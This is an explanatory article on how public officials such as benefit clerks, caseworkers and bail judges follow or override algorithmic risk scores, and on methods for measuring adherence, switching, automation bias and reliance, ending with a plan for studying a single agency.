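# How public officials use algorithmic recommendations, and how to study it

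## Officials, discretion and software that advises them

In many public agencies, officials who decide individual cases now receive a score or recommendation from a computer program, though the decision formally remains theirs. Child-protection caseworkers, police officers, benefit clerks and judges all work with such advice. Researchers study what officials do with it and whether the people whose cases they decide end up better or worse off.

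A clerk in a benefits office opens an application for housing support, and the screen shows a statistical model's estimate of the fraud risk, 8 out of 10. The clerk could send the file to an investigator because of the score. She could read the bank statements first, find nothing odd and approve the claim. She might send the file to an investigator because the rent looked too high, and would have done so without the score. She might distrust the software and ignore it, or believe it more readily when the applicant has a foreign surname. With forty files waiting, she might make whichever decision takes the least explaining. Someone who sees only the score and the outcome cannot tell most of these possibilities apart.

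### Why rules leave room for judgement

The clerk is a street-level bureaucrat, Lipsky's (1980) term in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over their cases. Discretion is officials' freedom to choose among outcomes in a case, within the limits set by law and their organisation. Lipsky argued that these choices together amount to the policy itself. A legislature writes the benefit rules, but clerks' decisions determine how those rules affect applicants.

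Lipsky doubted that more detailed rules reliably reduce officials' discretion. The regulations of American welfare departments were so extensive and changed so often that staff could hold to the basic requirements but had to choose among the rest. Police officers could not make an arrest for every infraction they saw. Some situations, such as a street encounter that may turn violent, are also too complicated for a script, and in others the public wants an official who responds to the particular person. Reformers therefore swing between uniformity and flexibility. In one of Lipsky's examples, health planners gave untrained ambulance dispatchers a programmed format for recognising emergencies, an early precursor of today's software. Other planners wanted to replace untrained admission clerks with health professionals, who would be more sensitive to patients' problems.

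How officials use their discretion depends heavily on how much time they have. Lipsky described legal-aid lawyers who were responsible for 80 to 100 clients but actively working for perhaps a dozen. He also cited an observer of one criminal court who found that 72 percent of cases took a minute or less. Under that pressure, an official may not even consider whether more information would be worth the trouble of finding. Officials cope by sorting people into types and by satisficing, which means settling for the first acceptable option because searching for a better one takes time or effort. A software-generated score suits this way of working very well because it arrives immediately and someone else has vouched for it.

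Workload does not fully explain how officials use discretion. Chang and Brewer (2022) read Lipsky as saying that discretion came from coping with administrative dilemmas and not from officials' own values. That is his main argument, but his account of the Boston Housing Authority shows that values mattered too. In 1968, under federal pressure to racially integrate its housing projects, the authority adopted a rule offering applicants places only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates. Many employees wanted to keep favouring elderly, poor white tenants. They told these applicants how to qualify as emergencies and processed everyone else routinely. Files often went missing, so an employee could also help a favoured applicant just by finding the right file. The plan failed. The volume of paperwork helped staff hide this favouritism, but it came from their own preferences. An agency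 that installs a scoring system to make decisions uniform may have similar employees.

### From street level to system level

Two decades later, Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, argued that in some large agencies computers had achieved what rulebooks could not. Their main case is the Dutch system of student grants. Officials there once knew many of their students personally and judged each application on its own facts, as they saw them. A girl might receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own studies.

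The agency began to automate its work in the mid-1960s, at first only storing information and printing letters. Each automated step then required the agency to standardise the step before it. A template for decision letters needs a fixed set of categories, and those categories determine which facts the agency has to collect. By the early 1980s, officers only accepted or rejected decisions that the computer proposed, and in practice, according to Bovens and Zouridis, they simply pressed the button to accept. After a new law of 1986, staff typed in application forms and the computer decided without an officer's approval. A person assessed the file only if the student lodged a formal objection. Later, students began to enter the data themselves, and the typists' jobs started to disappear.

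Bovens and Zouridis describe a shift from street-level to screen-level and then to system-level bureaucracy. A screen-level bureaucrat is an official who handles cases through a computer system that structures the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, software makes the routine decisions and discretion lies with the people who design it. Designers have to decide what a vague term in the statute means before the software can run, and their interpretation then applies to every applicant. The Dutch student-finance software, for example, contained an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected.

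Their other case is speeding. Until 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the matter, and a judge made the final decision. Then the legislature moved traffic offences from criminal to administrative law. Cameras now photograph the number plate, and a central agency's computers send out a fixed fine, whatever the circumstances. The new system removed the chance of a lower fine for drivers who could prove that a road sign had been missing.

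These are favourable cases for the argument. Lipsky had already described traffic duty as police work with little discretion, and Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to "decision-making factories" that process thousands of files under a legal framework. They wrote that automation is easiest where the law has an if/then structure, and they left open whether teaching, nursing or ordinary policing would change in the same way.

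More recent evidence from Denmark suggests that the types can coexist inside one office. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) studied four policy areas. In illness benefits, farm subsidies and property valuation, software made 70 to 80 percent of the decisions with no official involved. When a case was complex or essential data were missing, the system passed it to an official and suggested next steps. The fourth area, work retention, concerns people returning to employment after a long illness and produces about 120,000 decisions a year. An official handled every case there, with software suggesting procedural steps, and spoke to people fairly often to judge whether they could go back to work. Roehl and Crompvoets chose the four areas because they differ, so the percentages can't be generalized to Danish administration as a whole. The findings do suggest that when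 software decides the routine cases, the cases left for officials are disproportionately difficult.

*Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) discusses Ken Loach's film *I, Daniel Blake*, about a carpenter who struggles to navigate the benefits system after a heart attack. The chapter describes his case managers as bound by pre-programmed decision systems and "unwilling and unable" to do justice to his circumstances. The film is not evidence about real agencies, but the difference between "unwilling" and "unable" matters, because a better system might change very little if case managers are unwilling to help. If they are unable to help, the cause is how the agency built the system.

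### What the software puts on the screen

A decision aid is software that gives an official a score, a recommendation or a draft but does not formally make the decision. Decision aids differ in ways that affect how an official can respond to them.

*The Agency of Algorithms* (Peeters, 2020), a review of 63 publications, builds on the distinction between programs that apply fixed rules and programs that make statistical predictions. A program that calculates a student grant from parental income applies rules to facts, so an official who thinks the answer is wrong can check the income figure or look up the statute. A fraud score estimates how likely fraud is in a case with certain features, using patterns that a model has found in data about many people. The official will find the score hard to check because she cannot retrace patterns drawn from thousands of files. Learning that the applicant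 was honest does not show that the estimate was mistaken either, because a high risk is not a certainty. A prediction does not by itself settle what anybody is owed, so on paper it leaves the official more discretion than an entitlement calculation does. Real systems often combine rules and predictions. The Danish farm-subsidy system that Roehl and Crompvoets studied used image recognition and machine learning alongside a rule-based program.

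The form of the advice also affects how much discretion the clerk has. A score of 8 alone leaves her to decide what to do. A recommendation to "investigate" means that someone, probably among the system's designers, has already chosen the score that triggers an investigation. If the threshold were raised from 7 to 9, an applicant who scored 8 would be paid routinely instead of being flagged for investigation. An explicit recommendation therefore moves some of the clerk's discretion to the system level, even though she still makes the decision.

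Systems also differ in how much an official must do before anything happens. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, took three labels from the debate about military drones and applied them to tax enforcement:

- With a human in the loop, the software selects taxpayers for audit only when an inspector asks it to.
- With a human on the loop, the system sorts through tax data continuously and issues recommendations or even court summonses on its own initiative, and staff choose whether to carry them out.
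- With the human out of the loop, the software handles everything and no inspector reviews the case.

Peeters also uses the tax office as an example but draws the first boundary elsewhere. In that version, software that only selects targets for audit has a human in the loop, and software that also suggests what to do about them has a human on the loop. Neither version quite matches the usage for drones, where "on the loop" means that the weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and may override it. The difference matters when the official does nothing. If a summons needs an inspector's approval, a neglected file stays in the queue, but if the summons goes out unless an inspector cancels it, the taxpayer receives it even if the inspector never looks at the file. Human oversight is the general term for arrangements that let a person monitor, correct or stop an automated system. Legal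 duties of human review presuppose that the person will actually do so.

### Following advice and departing from it

Adherence means a decision that matches the advice, whether or not the advice caused it. A clerk who already planned to investigate a high rent adheres to a recommendation to investigate, and so does a colleague who follows the recommendation without opening the file. An override is a decision that departs from the advice. Both terms fit an explicit recommendation better than a score alone, because nobody can tell whether paying an applicant who scored 8 is an override until someone has specified what a score of 8 requires.

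Automation bias is undue deference to an automated system despite contrary information, or a failure to look for such information. The clerk shows it if the bank statements clear the applicant but she refers the case anyway because she assumes the computer is more likely to be right. Satisficing can lead to the same referral by a clerk who thinks poorly of the software and only wants to get through the pile, so Peeters treats the two as separate mechanisms. Training staff to be sceptical of the model might help with automation bias but would do little about satisficing.

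Algorithm aversion, by contrast, is reluctance to use algorithmic advice even where it would improve the decision. Overriding a bad score is part of a clerk's job and does not meet this definition, so a count of overrides cannot by itself show aversion.

Selective adherence means following advice more often when it fits a stereotype or prior belief about the person concerned. A clerk whose overall rate of adherence looks ordinary might still accept high fraud scores for applicants with foreign surnames and look for reasons to discount the same scores for other applicants.

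### Why judges appear beside clerks

Much of the research on risk scores concerns American bail judges, who decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Lipsky counted judges among his street-level bureaucrats, and the crowded courtrooms he described have much in common with a welfare office. Researchers study bail judges mainly because bail decisions are the best recorded of the decisions discussed here. Court files show what the judge ordered and, for defendants who went free, whether they came back for trial or were arrested again.

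Judges are unusual officials. They have legal training, and no line manager can tell them how to rule in a particular case, whereas a benefit clerk may have a supervisor, a target and a quarterly review. A judge can disregard a score with less risk to her career than a clerk can, so frequent overrides in court are weak evidence about what happens in a benefits office. But judges relied on other people's assessments long before they had risk scores. Lipsky mentioned judges who informally left sentencing decisions to probation officers.

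### Four views of what officials do

Researchers disagree about what usually happens when an official receives advice from software, and most of their positions come down to one of four.

- Design and organisation settle most of the matter before the official opens the file, a view that draws on Peeters's framework.
- Officials defer to the system, whether from trust in it or because agreement takes less effort and is easier to defend.
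- Officials keep their own judgement, and set the advice aside when it conflicts with their experience or their sense of what the case requires.
- Officials follow advice selectively, and accept it more readily when it confirms what they already believe about the person in front of them.

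## How following and overriding are measured

An agency's records may show that its benefit clerks followed the software's recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The clerks could have produced that figure without opening a file, or by reading every file, deciding for themselves and usually reaching the same answer as the software. People could therefore cite the figure as evidence either that officials defer or that they keep their own judgement.

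A high adherence rate can come from a clerk who ignores the software. Suppose the software recommends investigating 50 of 1,000 applicants and paying the other 950. A clerk who pays all 1,000 without looking at the screen adheres in 95 percent of cases, although she has overridden every recommendation to investigate. An adherence rate therefore means little unless the agency reports it separately for each kind of recommendation.

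Researchers need to know what the clerk would have decided without the advice. They can ask her before she sees it, or estimate her decision from similar cases in which nobody saw the advice.

### Counting agreement and switching

The adherence rate is the share of decisions that match the algorithm's advice, and the override rate is the share that depart from it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight of them reported the adherence rate, under the name "agreement fraction". Raees and Papangelis object that this measure doesn't show whether people were right to agree.

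The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the official switches to the advice. It leaves out cases in which she agreed with the advice from the start, because nobody can tell whether she followed the advice or her own judgment in those cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance in the same way, as the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from her own.

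To calculate a switch fraction, researchers need the official's judgement from before she saw the advice. Most experiments collect it by asking for a decision, showing the advice and then letting the person revise. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used a procedure of this kind. It comes from research on how people take advice from each other, where it is called the judge-advisor framework (*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*, 2025). A benefits system that displays the score as soon as the clerk opens the file leaves no record of the clerk's judgement before seeing the score.

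Over-reliance and under-reliance also depend on whether the advice was correct. An official over-relies when she accepts wrong advice and under-relies when she rejects correct advice.

### A worked example

An official decides 100 yes-or-no cases, then sees the advice and can change each decision. Her first decision matches the advice in 80 cases and differs in 20. In those 20 cases, the advice is right in 12 and wrong in 8. Each case has only two possible answers, so her first decision was right in the 8 cases where the advice is wrong. She switches to the advice in 7 of the 12 cases where it is right and 3 of the 8 where it is wrong, and she changes nothing in the other 80.

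| Disputed cases | She switches to the advice | She keeps her first decision | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice right | 7 (now correct) | 5 (still wrong) | 12 |
| Advice wrong | 3 (now wrong) | 5 (still correct) | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

Adherence rises from 80 to 90 percent, and the switch fraction is 10 out of 20, or 50 percent. She was right in 8 of the disputed cases at first and in 12 at the end. The agency could truthfully report that the advice improved her decisions, but applying the advice in all 20 cases would also have produced 12 right decisions. Compared with doing that, her review changed which applicants received a wrong decision but not how many.

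She accepted the advice in 7 of the 12 disputed cases where it was correct (58 percent) and in 3 of the 8 where it was wrong (38 percent). That gave her 12 correct decisions, compared with an average of 10 from tossing a coin in each case. This suggests she did not switch blindly, but with so few cases, the difference in acceptance rates could easily be due to chance.

Published formulas for over-reliance use different denominators. Among disputed cases, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) divides acceptances of wrong advice by the number of times the advice was wrong. That gives 3 out of 8, or 37.5 percent, and the matching figure for under-reliance is 5 out of 12, or 42 percent. The formulas in Raees and Papangelis's review divide both counts by all 20 disputed cases, which gives 15 percent for over-reliance and 25 percent for under-reliance. Someone comparing two studies could mistake this difference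 in arithmetic for a difference between officials. Separate denominators are better for comparing agencies, because a share of all disputed cases also depends on how often the advice is wrong.

The 80 undisputed cases may contain errors too. If the official and the software both got the same 10 wrong, the advice would be wrong in 18 cases overall, and her final decision would match it in 13 of them, or 72 percent. A researcher who had not collected her first decisions would see only the 72 percent and might conclude that she accepts nearly anything. But she reached 10 of those 13 wrong decisions by herself, so hiding the software from her would not have prevented those 10 errors, which matter just as much to the applicants.

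Guo and colleagues describe a contradiction that arises when researchers count only accepted errors. People who work with an AI often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet when researchers break down the mistakes, most of the loss may come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite. Guo and colleagues resolve this by separating how often people follow the advice from how well they choose when to follow it.

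Guo and colleagues' method compares the official with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Suppose the files in the example would allow the ideal decision-maker to get 16 of the 20 disputed cases right, or 15 if required to switch exactly half the time. The better of the official and the advice alone gets 12, so working together could add at most 4 correct decisions. The official loses 1 of those 4 by switching at the wrong rate (16 minus 15) and the other 3 by picking the wrong cases to switch on (15 minus 12). Telling her to trust the software more would address only the smaller loss. Guo and colleagues also measure losses in payoffs rather than errors, because a wrong choice matters little when the official and the software were about equally likely to be right.

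If advice is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise their rate of correct responses, so an improvement in that rate can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised this rate, called appropriate reliance, by 2.1 percentage points with one format of advice and by 3.8 points with another. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance. The explanations affected adherence about equally whether the advice was right or wrong, so there is no sign that they helped people tell the two apart.

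### Judgements on a scale

Some officials estimate a number, such as the probability that a child will come to harm or the amount that a family can contribute. For these judgements, researchers use the weight of advice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) defines it as

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

where u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ is her final estimate and m is the software's estimate. If a caseworker first puts a risk at 40 percent, sees a prediction of 60 and settles on 50, the weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. It is 0 if she stays at 40 and 1 if she adopts the 60.

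The distance between a caseworker's final estimate and the algorithm's prediction does not show how much the prediction changed her estimate. If the prediction is 60 and her final estimate is 59, the distance is 1 whether she started at 30 or at 59. She may well have deferred to the prediction if she started at 30, but it did not change her estimate at all if she started at 59.

The vertical bars in the formula discard the direction of the change, so a caseworker who reacts against the software by moving from 40 down to 30 also gets 0.5, rather than −0.5. When the advice is very close to the first estimate, small adjustments can produce large values: a caseworker who starts at 40, sees 41 and ends at 43 has a weight of advice of 3. When the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance how to treat such cases, and an average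 weight of advice is hard to interpret unless they report how they treated them.

### Deciding when the advice was right

Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance requires knowing the correct answer, which public agencies often don't. An experienced colleague can check whether a claimant meets an income rule. Risk scores are harder to check because later outcomes can test a large set of scores but usually not a single one. These tests also have a problem called selective labels, which means that an agency sees certain outcomes only for some decisions.

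Researchers can instead ask a panel of experienced officials to decide a sample of files without seeing the score or the original decision. If the panel members disagree with each other on a fifth of the files, researchers should not call every departure from the majority an error.

### Logs, interviews and observation

System logs cover every case, and collecting them doesn't disturb anyone's work. They can show that one office overrides twice as often as another, that officials accept more recommendations late in the day, or that almost nobody overrides a score of 10. But researchers can't tell from the logs what an official would have decided without the score.

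Logs can also make a disagreement look like adherence. Suppose a clerk thinks a fraud score is too high, finds an error in the recorded income and corrects it. The software recalculates, the score drops and the clerk approves the claim. If the log keeps only the latest score, it records an approval that matches the advice. The entry would be the same if the clerk had changed the income figure without good reason, just to get the score she wanted.

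A log may also record that a score existed without recording whether anybody looked at it. In one part of the forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants had to make a correct entry within a time limit before the AI's recommendation appeared, so the researchers could distinguish trying to get advice from receiving it. An agency could separately log whether the score was available, whether the clerk opened it and whether she stayed on the page. Timing can show that a clerk did not read the bank statements, for example if she decided four seconds after opening the file, but taking ten minutes doesn't show that she read them, because she may have been on the telephone.

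Interviews can provide information that logs don't record, such as why clerks edit inputs, what they think a score of 8 means and whether supervisors ask them to explain overrides. They are a less reliable measure of how much officials depend on the advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI system correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = .425). Statistically, stated reliance accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

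How people rate advice can also differ from how they use it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice. Officials have another reason to misdescribe their behaviour, because the law or their job description may require them to exercise independent judgement. An interviewer will get better answers by asking about a particular file from last week than by asking whether the official trusts the software.

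An observer who sits beside officials can see the order in which they open documents, who they consult and whether they write their reasons before or after looking at the score. This is the best way to discover that the real decision happens at an unexpected point, perhaps in a team meeting or when a supervisor allocates the files. But the observer can't see when an official silently agrees with the software, and officials may read files more carefully than usual when someone is watching. Observation also takes so much time that most researchers can cover only a few offices.

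### Invented cases and planted errors

In a survey experiment, researchers write fictional case files, vary one element at random and ask people what they would decide. One group might see a fraud score of 3 and another a score of 8 on an otherwise identical application. Because researchers assign the versions at random, a difference between the groups' decisions that is larger than chance would produce must come from the score. Researchers can also vary the applicant's name, the source of the advice or the evidence in the file.

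An experiment that compares people who saw an algorithm's prediction with people who saw no advice can't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of receiving any professional-looking number. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, criticised earlier experiments that made this comparison. In their own experiments, about whether to renew Dutch teachers' contracts, some participants saw the same score attributed to human experts. The experiments also included a written evaluation that conflicted with the score. A test for automation bias needs such a conflict, because without one, following the score may just be sensible.

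Invented cases remove much of what Lipsky thought shaped officials' decisions. Participants have no queue, no supervisor and no applicant in front of them, and their decisions don't affect real applicants. They may also give the answers they think the researchers approve of, particularly if the experiment seems to be about discrimination. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or crowd workers (people paid small sums for online tasks), and 7 simulated the AI instead of using a real one. Results from such participants can show how people in general treat advice, but they are weak evidence about experienced officials with targets to meet.

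Asking people for a judgement before they see the advice may change how they respond to it. They have at least looked at the file, and they may be reluctant to abandon an answer they have committed to. A clerk who sees the score on opening the file has not yet studied the case or committed to an answer. Researchers can test for this effect by dividing participants into a group that sees no advice, a group that sees it from the start, and a group that sees it only after making an initial decision. If the two groups that see advice reach similar final decisions, asking for the first judgement probably had little effect. The 2018 experiments on model interpretability took another precaution. In the version that measured weight of advice, participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they learned that a model existed.

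To find out whether people notice bad advice, researchers can put a few cases with deliberately wrong advice among ordinary ones and count how many people catch the errors. The file for each of these cases must contain something that contradicts the advice, since otherwise even a careful official would have no reason to reject it.

The apartment experiments show how much care it takes to measure following and overriding. The model gave great weight to the number of bathrooms, so the researchers looked for apartments whose prices it would overestimate. They wanted to compare two versions of the model, but no real apartment in their data got the same bad prediction from both. They invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because this apartment had no true price, they could measure how far participants departed from the prediction but not how accurate their answers were. In the first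 two experiments they put the misleading cases last, because people may trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

How often the advice is wrong also affects how participants treat it. If a third of the advice in an experiment is absurd, participants will start checking everything, so their behavior is weak evidence of how officials act in an office where a serious error occurs once a month. Researchers can make planted errors rarer, but they then need many more cases to observe enough of them.

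### Comparisons in live casework

When an agency introduces software in some offices before others, researchers can compare the changes in the two groups. Suppose the agency also calculates scores for old cases to see how often past decisions would have matched them. In the offices that receive the software first, the share of decisions that match the scores rises from 78 to 88 percent. Over the same months, it rises from 79 to 83 percent in the offices still waiting. The estimated effect of introducing the software is the 10-point rise minus the 4-point rise, or 6 percentage points.

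The calculation assumes that the two sets of offices would have changed by the same amount without the software. That is doubtful if the agency started with its most enthusiastic managers, or if the waiting offices were losing staff. Several years of earlier data help check whether the two sets were changing by similar amounts before the software arrived. Even a convincing estimate combines the effect of the software with the effects of everything introduced alongside it, including training, new forms and extra attention from headquarters. A before-and-after comparison in a single office is weaker still, because a new law or a rise in applications could explain the change.

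Researchers can use a cut-off design when the software changes its recommendation at a fixed score. If it recommends investigation at 70 points or more out of 100, applicants with 69 and 70 points should be nearly alike, but the software recommends investigating only those with 70. A sudden jump in investigations at 70 is evidence that the recommendation itself affected officials' decisions. The method fails if officials can adjust an input to push an applicant across the line, or if something else also changes at 70, such as a compulsory review by a supervisor. It also needs a finely graded score, because on a scale of 1 to 10, applicants who score 7 and 8 may differ considerably in their actual risk.

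The results of a cut-off design apply only near the threshold. They can't show whether officials would follow a recommendation about an applicant with 98 points, or ignore a low score when the file looks alarming. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) give this as one reason to randomise instead, since a randomised trial can estimate effects across the whole range of risk.

In a trial of this kind, the software calculates a score for every case but displays it only for a random selection. Researchers can then compare how often officials' decisions match the score when they can see it and when they can't. If the decisions match 90 percent of the time with the score displayed and 80 percent without it, displaying the score raised adherence by 10 percentage points. This gives the same comparison as the worked example without asking anybody for a first decision. But the 10 points are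 a net figure, so researchers can't tell from it how many officials moved towards the advice and how many, if any, reacted against it.

Officials also may not read a score that is displayed to them. In Grimon and Mills's trial, child-protection teams could consult a score for randomly chosen families, and they did so in at least 73 percent of those decisions. If offering a score raised adherence by 4 percentage points overall and officials opened it in 73 percent of cases, the effect in the cases where they opened it would be about 5.5 points (4 divided by 0.73), assuming that an unopened score has no influence.

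Randomising by case can underestimate the software's effect when the same officials handle cases with and without visible scores. A caseworker may learn from the visible scores that the model gives great weight to earlier reports, and begin to look for them in every file. The two groups of cases are then handled more alike. Randomising whole offices avoids most of this problem, but an agency may have only a dozen offices to randomise.

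Even a large randomised trial does not show why an official changed her decision. She might switch because she trusts the score, because it made her notice something in the file, or because overriding it requires a form. Researchers can learn more by logging which documents she opens after seeing the score. The trial also does not show what would happen if the software decided alone. Grimon and Mills had no group of cases decided this way because it was legally and practically infeasible in child protection, so they had to estimate that result indirectly.

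### How many cases a study needs

A study that is too small may find no effect even though one exists. For comparing two percentages, a rough rule for the number needed in each group is

n = 16p(1 − p)/d²

where p is the average of the two percentages, written as a decimal, and d is the difference between them. It gives the study about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms.

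Suppose 11 percent of officials follow a score that contradicts the file when they believe a human expert produced it, and researchers want to detect a rise to 15 percent when officials believe an algorithm did. Here p is 0.13 and d is 0.04. The formula gives 16 × 0.13 × 0.87 / 0.0016, or about 1,100 people in each group. Detecting a rise from 80 to 90 percent would take only about 200 per group. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

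A study can end up with too few participants if its designers guess the starting rate wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc designed their first experiment, with 605 participants, on the assumption that 30 percent would follow the human experts' score, but only about 12 percent did. They had aimed to detect a 50 percent increase in the odds of adherence (the number who follow the score divided by the number who do not). From a starting rate of 30 percent, that is a rise to about 39 percent, and the rough formula gives some 430 people per group. From 12 percent, it is a rise to only 17 percent, which requires about 800 per group. A small pilot would have revealed the lower rate.

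Dividing participants among many versions also makes small differences harder to detect. *Value alignment in the public sector* (Choi, Jo and Schnell, 2026) is a registered experiment on street-level bureaucrats that combines three management styles with four descriptions of an AI system's values. The plan was for 1,800 people in 12 groups, or about 150 in each, and the registration gives no minimum detectable effect. If the outcome were a yes-or-no decision that split participants evenly, a comparison of two groups of 150 could reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more. Pooling the management styles leaves 450 people for each description and lowers this threshold to about 9 points, but it does not help test whether a particular style and description work well together.

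The formula also assumes that every observation is independent. If a trial assigns whole officials to see or not see scores, fifty decisions by the same person provide less information than one decision each by fifty people. The usual correction multiplies the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of cases per official and r measures how alike one official's decisions are. With 50 cases per official and a modest r of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. Each group then needs about 3,900 cases instead of 1,100, or 78 officials.

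### A plan for studying one agency

A researcher with access to a single agency can begin with cheap, descriptive work and postpone the trial until she knows what to randomise.

1. **Map the screens.** Sit with people in every role and write down who sees the score, at what point and in what form. Record what an official must click or write to accept the advice and to override it, and what happens to the file if she does nothing. Include the staff who choose the thresholds and the supervisors who allocate cases.
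2. **Define an override.** Do this before looking at any results. If the software shows a score without a recommendation, either agree with the agency what each score calls for, or study how decisions vary with the score and avoid the word "override".
3. **Describe the logs.** Calculate adherence separately for each recommendation, office and official. Look for inputs that changed after the score appeared, and for decisions that came too quickly for anybody to have read the file.
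4. **Ask about particular files.** Use the logs to pick recent overrides, rapid acceptances and edited cases, and interview the officials who handled them. Observe some ordinary working days as well.
5. **Have colleagues decide a sample again.** They should see the file as it stood on the day of the decision, without the score or the outcome. Their answers give a rough idea of what officials decide without advice, and the disagreements among them show how much room for judgement the cases leave.
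6. **Test planted errors away from live cases.** Put closed or invented files into a training copy of the system, with a few wrong scores that the evidence contradicts. Ask half the participants for a first decision before they see the score.
7. **Look for comparisons in the agency's past.** A gradual introduction, a change of threshold or a week when the scores were unavailable may allow an estimate without any new intervention.
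8. **Run the software silently.** For a few months, let it calculate scores that nobody sees for a set of cases. This gives the rate at which unaided decisions match the advice, which the sample-size formula requires, and may expose faults in the software before it affects anyone.
9. **Randomise the display.** Register the main outcomes, the sample size and the rules for stopping in advance. Randomise by case if officials are unlikely to carry lessons from one file to another, and by team or office if they probably will.

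The data request should go in early, because agencies often overwrite what researchers need. It should cover:

- every version of the inputs and the score, with the time of each change, the model version and the threshold in force
- when the score became available, when the official opened it and when she decided
- the final decision, any written reason for an override, and codes in place of names for the official, supervisor and office
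- how the agency assigned the case and how many others were waiting
- appeals, reversals, repayments and later harm, for people on both sides of the decision
- characteristics such as sex and ethnic origin, where the law permits their use, so that researchers can check for selective adherence

Researchers should not put false scores on real applicants' files to see whether officials notice, because an official who doesn't notice may wrongly stop money that someone needs for rent. Hiding real scores from officials in a random group of cases is easier to defend, as long as nobody knows whether the scores help and those cases still receive the agency's normal treatment. That defence no longer holds once there is good evidence that the scores prevent or cause serious harm.

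Officials can consent to interviews and training exercises, but the people whose cases they decide often cannot consent to being studied. Grimon and Mills note that when child-protection workers decide not to investigate a family, the family often doesn't know that anyone reported them. Asking for their consent would disclose the report. An independent ethics committee then has to judge whether the study may go ahead without consent, and the researchers should collect only the information they need about the family.

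Officials also need protection from their employer. If managers can see each clerk's override rate, clerks will have a reason to agree with the software during the study, and perhaps afterwards. The agency should receive results only for groups large enough that it can't identify individuals. It should also agree beforehand that the researchers may publish an unfavourable result, and that someone outside the project team may stop the trial if applicants are being harmed.

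## Peeters's account: design and organisation shape the decision first

The view that design and organisation settle most of a decision draws mainly on Rik Peeters, a research professor of public administration at CIDE, a research centre in Mexico City. His article *The agency of algorithms* examines two remedies that critics of automated government often propose: making software transparent, so that officials can trace a result and find errors in it, and letting officials keep the discretion to override the result. Peeters objects that both remedies work only if officials use them. A clerk may never read the explanation of how the system reached its recommendation, or press the button that rejects it.

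The word "agency" in the title comes from science and technology studies, which examines how technologies shape what people do. Researchers in that field might say that a speed bump has agency because drivers slow down for it, whatever they think of the speed limit. A risk score has agency in the same sense if officials decide differently because of it, even though the law leaves the decision to them.

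Peeters reviewed existing publications and collected no new data. In March 2020 he searched two academic databases for work on algorithms in public administration and policy journals, then followed citations forwards and backwards from what he found. He kept publications in English or Dutch, mostly from the previous ten years, and left out technical papers, detailed legal analyses and studies of private companies. He then marked the passages describing how software affected officials' behaviour, either through its design or through the way people used it.

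### Three design choices

How far an agency automates a task determines what an official can still override. Peeters argues that if the software only selects files or proposes what to do with them, a clerk can inspect and change the result, although a proposal becomes the default. Under full automation, nobody can override a result. Someone at the agency could still examine how the system selects people, though Peeters thinks this unlikely. Even a fully automated system depends on human choices, because designers specify what it should look for and often which data it may use.

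The type of output affects who in the agency understands how it was produced. When software applies rules, its designers can see how it reaches each result, but the clerks who use it to process routine cases usually can't. When software makes predictions using patterns that a machine-learning model found by itself, even the designers may be unable to explain the results. Agencies tend to use predictions for less routine work, such as child protection, where caseworkers have a lot of discretion. These caseworkers can reject a prediction but have few ways to judge whether they should.

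The third variable is organisational scope, meaning whether the software serves one official, a whole agency or several agencies at once. Bovens and Zouridis had in mind a single organisation that ran the entire process. Peeters adds two arrangements in which one organisation holds the data and another makes the decision:

- In a chain decision, organisations work in a fixed order towards a common result, as when the police pass information to a prosecutor. They usually share a legal framework and define their data in the same way.
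- In a network decision, many organisations take data from a common source and use it for their own purposes. They have no fixed order, no common definitions and no routine way of telling each other about errors.

Suppose a benefits office uses a municipality's address records to decide who shares a household. Municipal staff don't know what the office does with an address, and the office's staff don't know how the municipality established it. The two groups may also mean different things by "living at an address". An official in the benefits office usually has little discretion over such a record because her office depends on the municipality for it.

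### Why officials may leave an override unused

Peeters finds three reasons why officials may not override the software even where the design allows it, and one reason why they may. The first reason they may not is bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for decision-making by people with limited information, time and mental capacity. Officials may misread a score. Peeters cites Hannah-Moffat's finding that even well-trained practitioners often mistook correlation for causation when interpreting offenders' risk scores, and Werth's finding that parole officers in California tended to see a high-risk offender as an inherently dangerous person. The officer thus treats an estimate that 40 in 100 similar people will reoffend as a fact about the individual.

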